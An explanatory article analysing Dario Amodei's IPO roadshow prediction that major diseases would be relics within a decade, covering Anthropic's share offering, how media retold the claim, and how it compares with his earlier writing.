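# Dario Amodei's disease-cure prediction in Anthropic's IPO roadshow video (November 2026)

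## What was said, and in what share offering

Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It marketed them with a video of about 42 minutes on its website. In the video, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its seven co-founders, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would belong to the past in under ten years. Doctors, biotech executives and critics of the AI industry attacked the prediction within two days. Most objected to the medical claim, and some to its use in marketing shares.

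### The words

Amodei said of current illnesses, "things like cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness", that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." The wording comes from TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), which quotes the passage at greatest length. Amodei also said that "if we do this right", people could bring about "an age of miracles" in which humanity would solve "problems that have eluded us for millennia". He said that "the company which gets the risks right" would also have "the license to operate that society trusts", and that society would believe it could build the benefits in the right way. Constantin (2026) quoted the same passage in *Can AI cure cancer?* for The Next Web.

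Amodei hedged twice. He said "I think" in the middle of the first sentence, directly before the time limit. Taken strictly, that means he was sure the diseases would become relics and was giving only the date as his opinion. But people do not speak that strictly, and a generous listener could apply "I think" to the whole sentence. The condition "if we do this right" is in the sentence about an age of miracles, not the one about diseases. Whether a viewer would apply it to the diseases too depends partly on how closely the two sentences follow each other in the video, and neither TechSpot nor Constantin gave a time stamp. Anthropic's IPO site divides the recording into eleven chapters.

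The disease sentence is also vague. It does not use the word "cure" or mention AI or Anthropic, though viewers of a video selling shares in an AI company would probably assume that AI was the cause. "Relics of the past" could describe diseases that nobody catches any more, such as smallpox, or diseases that still occur but that doctors know how to prevent and treat, such as scurvy. Those would be very different outcomes for cancer, and Amodei's phrase fits either. The time limit is much clearer, because "less than a decade" counted from the day of the video ends in November 2036.

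### The offering

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before a US company can complete one, it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares. The statement, usually on Form S-1, describes the company's business, finances and risks. The part meant for investors is called the prospectus, and it is "preliminary" until the company sets a share price.

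On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for its IPO to the SEC. Fiegerman (2026) reported that the company had not yet set the number or price of the shares and could list as soon as the autumn.

The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It still had blanks for the price and share count, but its cover described the shares on offer as Class A common stock, with one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share of another class, carrying 50.1% of the voting power on most matters put to stockholders. A separate body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would have the power to elect a majority of the board. Members of the public who bought shares would therefore have very little say in running the company. Anthropic is also a public benefit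 corporation, which legally obliges it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose.

The same cover carries a warning that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor vouched for the accuracy of the prospectus. Filing information with the agency puts it on record but does not mean the agency endorses it.

Anthropic then held its roadshow, in which a company and its banks market the shares before the price is final. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches IPO roadshow with $64B fundraising goal*, described a roadshow as a series of promotional events for institutional investors, meaning large professional buyers such as pension funds. Anthropic's roadshow also included the video on its IPO site, which anyone could watch. During the live part of the roadshow, Amodei appeared on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head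 of JPMorgan Chase, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. JPMorgan Chase was one of the offering's lead underwriters, the firms that sell the shares to investors. Amodei told Dimon, "We're very paranoid" about AI safety.

Anthropic (2026) published the terms on 10 November, the day the roadshow opened. It planned to sell 825,000,000 shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each, and had applied to list them on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol "ANT". At those prices the sale would raise $57.75 billion to $64.35 billion. The underwriters would also have 30 days to buy up to 123,750,000 more shares. At the top of the price range, those extra shares would come to about $9.65 billion, but Deutscher put the figure at $965 million, a tenth of that. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Nvidia,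 Google and Microsoft, were to buy a further $26 billion of shares in a separate private sale.

Anthropic was selling 801,351,354 of the shares itself, and "certain existing stockholders" were selling the other 23,648,646. Deutscher identified these stockholders as the seven co-founders, who stood to make $250 million each. At $74, the middle of the price range, the stockholders' shares come to $1.75 billion, or $250 million for each of seven people, which matches Deutscher's figure. So when Amodei spoke about the end of cancer in the company's video, he was about to sell some of his own shares.

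A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, still listed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Nasdaq had by then approved the listing. Euronews, in *Anthropic’s IPO price is due today. What should investors know?* (2026), expected the final price on 18 November, and trading began on the 19th. Tomlin (2026), in *LIVE*, reported a price of $83, which valued Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and noted that the company had enlarged the offering. Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, put its size at $81 billion. At $83 a share, that is roughly 980 million shares, about 150 million more than in the 17 November filing.

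Investors paid $5 a share above the top of the range and bought more stock than Anthropic had first offered. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times what it had been a year earlier. That growth is enough to explain the demand, so it would be rash to attribute any of the demand to the disease prediction.

A forward-looking statement is one about the future, such as a forecast, a plan or an expectation. Amodei's sentence about diseases is an example. Nobody could show in November 2026 that it was true or false, so a buyer could only judge whether he had good grounds for it. Anthropic also gives its third-quarter revenue as $17.0 billion on the page that hosts the video. That is a statement about the past, which anyone with access to the accounts can check.

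### The date of the video

The video appeared on 10 November, though some reports give a different day. Anthropic's announcement of the roadshow and Constantin's account of the video both have the 10 November date. *Anthropic发布IPO路演视频* (2026), a brief from the Chinese financial news service Yicai (第一财经), reported at 22:52 that evening that the video was on Anthropic's website.

Two later reports point to 11 November. TechSpot, in an article dated 12 November, called the video "released yesterday", which would be correct only if its reporter wrote the line a day before it ran. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), dates Amodei's statement to 11 November. The time difference between California and Beijing does not explain that date, because Yicai published its report before midnight in China.

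### How the claim changed in retelling

Many people learned of the prediction from a short clip of the video that an X account named NIK posted on 10 November. The caption said Anthropic's chief executive predicted the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years" and ended with the word "ACCELERATE". The post had 2.45 million views by the time Marcus (2026) reproduced it two days later in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, thought the prediction absurd.

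NIK's caption was fairly close to Amodei's words. It kept the four diseases and the time limit, and "predicts" was accurate. It omitted "I think" and changed "relics of the past" to "cured". The second change narrows the claim, because prevention can also make a disease a relic without curing those who already have it.

Headlines departed further from his words. TechSpot had Amodei "promise" that AI "will eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's. On the Spanish medical news site Redacción Médica, *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) likewise reported a promise that AI will cure cancer in less than ten years. "Eliminate" is a fair rendering of "relics of the past", arguably a better one than "cured". Adding "promise" is more serious, because it implies that Amodei took responsibility for bringing the cures about, when in the passage he only predicted them. Both headlines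 also left out mental illness, the part of the prediction that Marcus had singled out as "absolute fantasy".

Other outlets understated the forecast. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reduced it to a claim few people would dispute. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) weakened it further, since a slightly better drug for each disease would make that headline true. The ifeng report used "may" where Amodei had said "will be". Readers of these versions would have struggled to understand why anyone was angry.

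Some articles stated the claim more strongly in the headline than in the summary. Constantin's headline referred to Amodei's claim that "AI will end cancer", while the page's summary said he told investors that AI "could cure cancer". Shrivastav's headline for *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* referred to Big Tech's "promise", while the summary described what AI "could help eliminate". The most misleading change may be the smallest, the omission of "I think" in 박 (2026), *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"*. This Korean report, which relied on Business Insider, put the rest of the sentence in quotation marks, so a reader would take the unhedged version for Amodei's exact words.

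| Version | What happens to the diseases | How certain | Diseases named | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei in the video | "relics of the past" | "will be", with "I think" before the date | cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness, as examples | less than a decade |
| NIK's caption, in Marcus | "cured" | "will be" | the same four | less than 10 years |
| TechSpot, headline | "eliminate" | a promise | cancer, Alzheimer's | within a decade |
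| Redacción Médica, headline | cure | a promise | cancer | less than 10 years |
| Constantin, headline | "end" | "will" | cancer | within a decade |
| Shrivastav, headline | "end" | a promise, put as a question | cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease | none |
| 박, quotation | relics of the past | will be, without "I think" | the same four | within 10 years |
| 凤凰网, headline | become history | may | cancer, heart disease and other major diseases | within 10 years |
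| Ramesh, headline | "help cure" | "could" | "major diseases" | within 10 years |
| EconoTimes, headline | "less intractable" | "could" | "four diseases" | less than 10 years |

Some critics were responding to NIK's caption, but others doubted the prediction even when they saw Amodei's actual sentence. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, wrote above NIK's post that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible". The journalist Meg Tirrell posted the sentence accurately, including "I think", and asked people in biology for their view. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that it would be amazing but was "not likely". Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-medicine company, replied "Cured in under a decade?", reading "relics of the past" as "cured" even though Tirrell's post gave the exact quotation.

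## The part medicine plays in the pitch to investors

The disease forecast drew most of the attention, but medicine seems to take up only a small part of the video. Only one of the eleven chapter titles listed on Anthropic's IPO site has an obvious connection with medicine. It is "Bristol Myers Squibb", the name of a large American drug company.

### The eleven chapters

A reader can work out from the titles what an investor would need to believe at each stage to want the shares. "Our opportunity and core advantages" follows the introduction, and there the investor has to believe that businesses will spend a great deal on AI and that rivals will not take most of the money. For "Product and platform", the investor has to believe that customers will keep paying for Claude and build their own software around it.

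"Frontier and safety research" requires the investor to believe more, namely that Anthropic's models will stay among the best and that its safety work helps the business, or at least does not hold it back much. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, that the core business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Drugs are part of that plan only as one of many things a better model might be good at.

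"Approach to compute" covers the chips and data centres that Anthropic needs. Mowshowitz put its commitments to pay for them at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year, and at that rate the commitments equal almost twelve years of revenue. Anthropic will presumably spread the payments over many years, but an investor still has to believe that revenue will grow several times over.

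"Enterprise strategy" is about large organisations, where that growth should come from. For "Financial model", the investor has to believe that the sales will turn into lasting profits. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, meaning that about 11 cents of each dollar of revenue remained after running costs, though the adjusted figure leaves out some costs. The last chapter is the conclusion.

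The remaining three chapters are about customers: Bristol Myers Squibb, the consulting firm Accenture and the insurer AIG. They give investors reason to believe that big, cautious organisations already rely on Claude. The Bristol Myers Squibb chapter comes straight after the one on safety research. That order would suit an argument linking medicine to safety, but Anthropic may just have spaced out the customer chapters, which are the fifth, seventh and ninth.

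### What Anthropic sells to drug companies

Bristol Myers Squibb became a showcase customer about six months before the roadshow. The drug company announced on 20 May 2026 that it would use Claude in research, clinical development, manufacturing, commercial operations and corporate functions, according to 1stOncology's *Bristol Myers Squibb Announces Strategic Agreement with Anthropic* (2026). BioPharma Asia's *Bristol Myers Squibb announces strategic agreement with Anthropic* (2026) reported that more than 30,000 employees would have access. Neither report gives a price.

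Bristol Myers Squibb set three near-term priorities. One was to have its engineers and data scientists write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. OPEN MINDS's *Bristol Myers Squibb & Anthropic Agreement Positions Claude AI Enterprise* lists another as putting Claude into clinical and operational workflows. The software work is much the same as a bank or an airline would want from Claude. The clinical work is closer to medicine, but a drug company has a lot of paperwork, and that is probably much of what Claude can help it with soon.

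Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, reported that a document review that used to take 100 hours would take 11 with Claude. Udinmwen also reported that a large drug company was relying on Claude to predict whether expensive new clinical trials would succeed. Both uses could be valuable to customers. A company that abandons a hopeless trial early saves the cost of running it, and would pay for that saving even if it never cured a disease. So Anthropic can make money from drug companies for years without Amodei's forecast coming true. An 89% cut in review time is also hardly evidence that Alzheimer's disease will soon be cured.

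### What Anthropic is building

Anthropic expanded further into medicine on 30 June 2026, when it announced Claude Science, a product for scientists, and its own drug discovery programme. *Anthropic进军AI制药，推出整合超60个数据库的Claude Science，聚焦被忽视疾病* (2026), a brief on the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界) that AI generated from other sources, described both. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) covered them in July, along with Anthropic's grants for rare disease research.

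At its launch, Claude Science ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an existing Anthropic model, and connected it to more than 60 scientific databases and to tools for work such as predicting the structure of proteins. A scientist gives a task to a main AI agent, which passes parts of it to other agents that search the literature, run calculations, draw charts and draft text. A separate agent checks the citations and arithmetic. Anthropic offered a test version to paying business customers. For an investor, Claude Science is another way of selling Claude, and Anthropic could earn money from it fairly soon.

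The drug discovery programme is different because Anthropic itself is looking for medicines. It chose to concentrate on diseases that drug companies neglect because the commercial returns are poor. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, the day after the public IPO filing, mentions programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. These are good causes, but even complete success would not cure any of the four diseases that Amodei named. Those include cancer and heart disease, which are among the most crowded and lucrative fields in medicine.

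The programme does not look like a way to make large profits from drugs either. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said, in JRJ's Chinese rendering, that the company had to go through drug development itself to learn how to build the right models and tools for the industry. That is a sensible reason for a software company to discover drugs, but any financial return would then come mostly through better software. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may also spend money on neglected diseases for reasons other than profit. This matters to investors who want a drug company's returns.

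Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported on 18 September that Anthropic had also built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Kauderer-Abrams confirmed. The laboratory's stated purpose, to explore how AI could support basic biological research, is a long way from developing a product. A company representative gave that purpose later, according to 박, who was relaying a report by Business Insider.

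The October post describes research partnerships with six organisations that develop new medicines: Bristol Myers Squibb, BigHat Biosciences, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. Anthropic wrote that it had learned how Claude could support drug development and how Claude would need to improve. Udinmwen reported that, in work of this kind, Claude Code helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70% while raising cell activity tenfold. Cell activity is a laboratory measure, so an increase may or may not benefit patients.

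A prominent hire and some acquisitions also suggest ambition. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced on 19 June that he was joining Anthropic. 박 also reported that Anthropic had been buying biotech start-ups, but gave no names or prices. The reports on the laboratory and the drug programme give no costs either. Anthropic can afford all this, since Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand. But to judge whether medicine was a major investment or a sideline, an investor would need to know what share of that money was going into it.

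### The hope of ending diseases

Amodei's forecast goes far beyond the software and the drug programme. It came with a deadline but no deals or sums. In the prospectus, Anthropic expresses the same hope more cautiously. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) quoted the company's statement that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine", potentially curing diseases such as cancer. The founders' letter also mentions cures.

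CBS News seems to overstate the role of medicine when it presents curing diseases as Anthropic's plan for sustaining growth after the IPO. If Mowshowitz is right, the main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the chapter titles suggest that Anthropic mostly wants to sell software to large organisations. The CBS account fits with this only if medicine is one of the markets Anthropic hopes to reach once its models are much better, and it may well be one of the largest.

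When a drug company uses Claude to find a cure for a cancer, that company would normally own the drug and collect the money from selling it. Anthropic would collect its software fees, which might be about the same if the drug had failed. It would do much better if it owned some of the drugs or had a right to a share of their sales. Without such rights, most of the gain would go to patients and drug companies, so investors excited about cures have reason to look for them in Anthropic's contracts.

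### What medicine adds to the revenue

Anthropic reports its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion as a single total for all industries. It also reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, over twelve times as many as a year earlier. The research firm Sacra, using the amended filing of 2 November, reports that no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that the five largest provided about 25%. Neither Anthropic nor Sacra gives a figure for life sciences. If Anthropic discloses one anywhere, it should be in the notes to the accounts in the full prospectus, where an investor buying shares because of the medical claims could start looking.

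Without a figure, a rough calculation can show how much business medicine would have to bring in to matter. If Bristol Myers Squibb paid $200 a month for each of 30,000 employees, the total would be $18 million a quarter, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The real price is unknown, so the $200 is invented. If heavy use pushed the price up to $1,000 a month, the total would be $90 million a quarter, or about 0.5%.

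Sacra's figures suggest that the true amount is not vastly higher. Customers outside the top five provided 79% of third-quarter revenue, which leaves about $3.6 billion for the top five, or an average of roughly $710 million each. To match that average, Bristol Myers Squibb would have to pay nearly $8,000 a month for each of those 30,000 employees, which is very unlikely.

| Assumed payment per employee per month | Bristol Myers Squibb's payments per quarter | Share of Anthropic's $17.0 billion | Similar customers needed for 10% of revenue |
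|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $18 million | 0.1% | about 94 |
| $1,000 | $90 million | 0.5% | about 19 |

The last column helps in thinking about the share price. An investor who paid the IPO price of $83 might consider a tenth of it, $8.30, to be for medicine. If a dollar of medical revenue is worth as much as any other, medicine would have to bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, or $1.7 billion a quarter, to justify that. At $200 a month per employee, that would take about 94 customers the size of Bristol Myers Squibb, and there are probably not that many drug companies of that size in the world. At $1,000 a month, it would take about 19, which is conceivable.

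The investor could reply that medicine deserves a higher price per dollar of revenue because it will grow faster than the rest of the business. It might, but the rest of the business is also growing very fast. Mowshowitz, using an early revenue figure of $16.8 billion, put growth from the second quarter to the third at 45%, and thought that disappointing. Revenue from drug companies would have to grow faster than that to increase its share of the total, and nobody can check whether it is doing so without knowing how large it was to begin with.

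The shares may still be worth buying. An investor who would pay $83 a share for the software business alone gets the chance of medical profits at no extra cost. The forecast is a problem only for an investor who would not buy without it, because that investor is paying for profits they cannot estimate.

### The "license to operate"

Amodei did give investors a reason to connect medicine with Anthropic in particular, and the reason was safety. Spelled out, his argument about the "license to operate" is roughly this:

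1. AI will soon be able to do enormous good, such as ending major diseases.
2. AI is also dangerous, so society will let only a company that it trusts build the most powerful systems and deliver that good.
3. Society will trust the company that handles the dangers well.
4. Anthropic is that company.

Amodei did not name Anthropic at step 4, but viewers of a video promoting its shares would very likely have understood that Anthropic would be the one to deliver the benefits.

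The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, called the argument the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had come across. Many people are puzzled that a business would keep talking about the dangers of its own product, and the argument explains why Anthropic does.

The disease forecast is only step 1, and it gives investors no reason to prefer Anthropic. An investor who believes AI will end cancer could buy shares in any leading AI developer, or in the drug companies that use AI. Anthropic's rivals make similar forecasts. TechSpot noted that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had said a week earlier that AI would make significant strides in biology and health within 12 to 18 months. The case for buying Anthropic's shares in particular rests on the steps about trust.

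Step 2 is weaker for medicine than it sounds, because drug regulators decide whether a medicine may go on sale based on evidence about the medicine. A drug that scientists found with a reckless company's AI would face the same trials as one they found with Claude. Public trust could still matter earlier, because governments may restrict AI models or refuse permission for data centres. But that would affect everything Anthropic sells, and drugs are only a small part of it.

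Step 3 assumes that the public will tell AI companies apart. Reece doubted this, and worried that too much "doom and gloom" would leave people unwilling to trust any AI company. PBS News' *Anthropic says risks for investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) reported a related danger: Anthropic's filing lists public hostility among the risks to its business. If a rival's system caused a disaster, angry voters might well demand restrictions on every AI company, including the careful ones.

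Anthropic might also struggle to stay ahead on trust. According to Mowshowitz, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does. That position is reasonable, since slowing down alone might hand the lead to someone less careful. But an industry-wide slowdown, Anthropic's best hope for safety, would remove part of its advantage over competitors because it would no longer stand out for slowing down.

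On step 4, TechSpot's reporter suspected that society would not trust Anthropic even if it cured cancer, because of the number of AI incidents and Amodei's own warnings of destruction.

The argument works better if it is about customers' trust. A drug company that uses Claude hands over unpublished research and perhaps information about patients. An insurer such as AIG could also lose a great deal because of a careless supplier. If companies like these choose Claude because they think Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, then safety brings in revenue that benefits Anthropic's shareholders and not OpenAI's. That is a real reason to buy Anthropic's shares, but it applies to insurance as much as to medicine and doesn't depend on any disease being cured.

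### Medicine as a way to win trust

In the video, Anthropic argues that trust will let it deliver cures. In meetings with prospective investors over the summer, it had also made nearly the opposite argument, that its medical work would produce trust. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism* relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 11 August, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic expected its growing health and biology work to improve public opinion of AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash*, described the same tactic across the industry.

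Both arguments can be true, since a little trust might allow some medical progress, which would then earn more trust. But the cycle can't start without some medical progress. Amodei seemed to recognise this in August, when he said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

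Earlier in 2026, Amodei had apparently opposed using medicine in this way. The Information, a technology news site, described a meeting between Anthropic and its investors and advisers, held when the company was doing very well and public opinion of AI was very poor. A director suggested a charm offensive like those of Microsoft and Facebook in their boom years, stressing what AI could do for areas such as drug discovery. Amodei refused. "That's what people have done in the past," he said, according to someone who was there. "The stakes here are more existential." Anthropic never ran the campaign. During the football World Cup that summer, it showed a television commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones, and urged people to ask "hard questions" about AI.

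The quotations come from one unnamed person, so they may not be exact. If they are roughly right, Amodei may have changed his mind by August, when Anthropic was telling investors something very close to what the director had proposed. Or he may have objected only to presenting good news without mentioning danger. The video fits the second explanation fairly well, because he followed the disease forecast with a remark about getting the risks right.

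## How the wording compares with Anthropic's letter and Amodei's earlier statements

Amodei had been forecasting the end of major diseases for two years before the roadshow. He gave the fullest version in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of more than 14,000 words published in October 2024. He later repeated the forecast on television and social media, and he and his co-founders put a version in their letter to investors. The diseases named, the conditions attached to the forecast and the verbs used changed from version to version.

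| Date and setting | Diseases named | Time allowed | Condition | Strength of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, essay | cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness and others, with separate goals | 5–10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI" | powerful AI exists | "could", "seem possible", "can probably" |
| Before September 2026, *60 Minutes* interview | most cancers, Alzheimer's | 5–10 years | AI works with leading scientists | could help |
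| 15 August 2026, post on X | cancer | none | none | no forecast: he called the claim a cliché |
| August and September 2026, other reported posts | most diseases | 5–10 years | in September, AI at every stage of medical research | could |
| 26 October 2026, founders' letter | cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic and major infectious diseases | none in the passages on cures | none | "potentially curing", "within reach" |
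| 10 November 2026, roadshow video | cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | less than a decade | none in the disease sentence | "will be", with "I think" before the date |
| 19 November 2026, listing day | his father's illness, unnamed | a century of progress in a decade | AI is powerful enough and works with people | could |

### When the clock starts

In the essay, Amodei counted the five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", not from publication. He described that arrival as "the threshold at which the 5-10 year clock starts counting". He defined powerful AI as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that could do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to run. Millions of copies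 could work at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought powerful AI might come as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

Amodei expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, and he called the result the "compressed 21st century". By his estimate, major discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. He based the prediction on a guess that powerful AI could make them come at least ten times as fast.

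His evidence was that a small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often years after they first became possible. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind CRISPR but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. This is a good reason to think more talent would help, but a much weaker reason to think the speed-up would be tenfold rather than threefold. At three times the usual rate, a decade would bring only 30 years of progress.

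Amodei expected some delays to remain despite AI's intelligence, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He was therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, but he thought trials of highly effective drugs could go quickly.

### A separate goal for each disease

In the video, Amodei predicts that all four diseases will become relics. The essay set a separate goal for each, as EconoTimes pointed out soon after the video appeared.

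For cancer, Amodei's goal was to eliminate most of it. He wrote that reductions of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible", though some rare and difficult cancers might persist. Cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year for decades, which he thought put human scientists on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A fall of 2% a year would cut the death rate by 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100. That would eliminate most cancer deaths, but to reach 95% in a decade, AI would have to achieve more than a century of progress at that rate.

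Amodei's goal for Alzheimer's disease was prevention, and he warned that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse, so some people could still have the disease after the forecast had come true. His goal for heart disease was the most modest, "improved treatment", which also applied to diabetes, obesity and other conditions. He considered most of that group easier to solve than cancer, and deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half. He thought most mental illness could probably be cured, but he admitted that he was not an expert in psychiatric disease and that conditions rooted in the structure of the brain might be harder.

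The phrase "relics of the past" goes further than any of these goals, and the gap is widest for heart disease. The idea is also in the essay, though Amodei presented it there as a hope and in the video as a forecast. He wrote that he hoped any mention of disease would one day sound to his friends' children "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us".

### Whether the video drops the condition

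The video's sentence about disease does not mention powerful AI. Amodei may have dropped powerful AI as a condition, or he may have assumed that it already existed or soon would. His earlier dates for its arrival suggest that he left it out because he expected it soon.

In the essay, he imagined the whole list coming true "7-12 years from now", on what he called an aggressive AI timeline. Twelve years from October 2024 is October 2036, and the video's "less than a decade" ends in November 2036, so his latest date hardly moved in two years. But in 2024 he presented that timing as the result of unusually fast AI progress, and by 2026 he was predicting it without that condition.

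In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. Fortune (2026) noted that he gave shorter timelines for some of AI's dangers as well as its benefits. If powerful AI arrived in January 2028, scientists would have almost nine years before the video's deadline, which is enough for most of the essay's five-to-ten-year range but not for the slow end. If it arrived in January 2032, they would have less than five years, and the forecast would fail by the essay's figures.

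The video's forecast is therefore reasonable only for someone who shares Amodei's expectations about AI. An investor who thinks powerful AI won't arrive until 2035 should read the essay as a forecast for 2040 to 2045. The sentence about disease doesn't indicate that this adjustment is needed.

The phrase "if we do this right" refers to people handling AI well, so it does not replace the missing condition about how capable the AI is. Many viewers of the short clip may not have heard the phrase. In Reece's transcription of the clip, Amodei goes directly from the diseases to the company that gets the risks right.

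Amodei had been more careful seven weeks earlier, on 23 September. He said that curing most diseases in five to ten years might be possible if people used AI at every stage of biomedical research, and he granted that the goal sounded hard to reach, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (界面新闻, 2026). Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, also reported that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may represent a new way of editing genes. If that finding holds up, it would be the kind of discovery on which Amodei had based his essay.

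### The founders' letter

Amodei and his six co-founders were more cautious in their letter to investors, which Anthropic published with its first public filing on 26 October. Constantin quoted two of its passages on cures. In one, the founders were firm that AI will speed up medical progress but wrote only of "potentially curing" diseases. In the other, they wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". Neither passage has a deadline. Doctors would not yet have a cure that was only within reach, and the founders did not estimate how much longer that would take.

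Their list of diseases also differs from the one in the video. It includes cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness. In 2024, Amodei had been especially confident about infectious disease, expecting reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it. In the video he left out infectious disease and named mental illness, a subject on which he had said he was not an expert. He was only giving examples, so the choice may mean little, but it made the forecast harder to defend.

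The founders also claimed that Anthropic's work can cut the time to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes", which a buyer could hope to check. Securities law determines whether a roadshow video may go further than the prospectus, but the letter is a better guide than the video to what Amodei was prepared to put in writing under his name.

### The August post on public distrust

Amodei knew many people would react badly to a forecast like the one in the video. On 15 August he wrote on X that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that "most people think it is deceptive". Constantin reported that Amodei believed only results would change their minds: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

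He was describing how the claim sounded to other people and did not say it was false. In the same post he cited his 2024 essay to rebut the charge that his public statements had been too negative. On 28 August, The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported that in a recent post he had again given a timeline of five to ten years for curing most diseases. So he still believed the forecast, though he thought repeating it would win few people over.

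Yet Amodei repeated the prediction in November, in a video made to sell shares. Perhaps he thought investors were a different audience, because they have to guess at the future when they buy shares, while the public can wait for results before deciding whether to trust AI companies. Anthropic weakened that excuse by putting the video on a public website, and several doctors responded much as he had predicted in August.

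An OpenAI employee who replied to the August post doubted that even real cures would be enough to earn the public's trust. She pointed out that drug companies regularly produce advances, yet the public still trusts them less than almost any other industry. She expected people to judge AI companies on prices, access and power as well.

Amodei had given himself a similar warning in the 2024 essay. He wrote that AI companies that talk about the technology's amazing benefits can sound like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for praising what one owns. One sentence in a 42-minute video is not much time, but he also wrote that he was often put off by AI leaders who talked like prophets leading their people to salvation, and "an age of miracles" comes fairly close to that.

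### The belief and the share sale

The essay is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the forecast for the IPO, because he published it almost twenty months before Anthropic submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June 2026. He also made much the same forecast on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, where, according to 凤凰网, he said that AI might help to find treatments for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan. The posts of August and September are weaker evidence, because by then Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares.

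Anthropic needed money long before the IPO. The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* (2024) treated the original essay as a pitch for funds, and joked that asking for so much money requires a lofty reason. The suspicion is fair, but it would apply to almost anything the head of a young AI company publishes, since such companies are nearly always raising money. An essay written purely to attract investors would probably have left out the warning that everything in it "could very easily be wrong".

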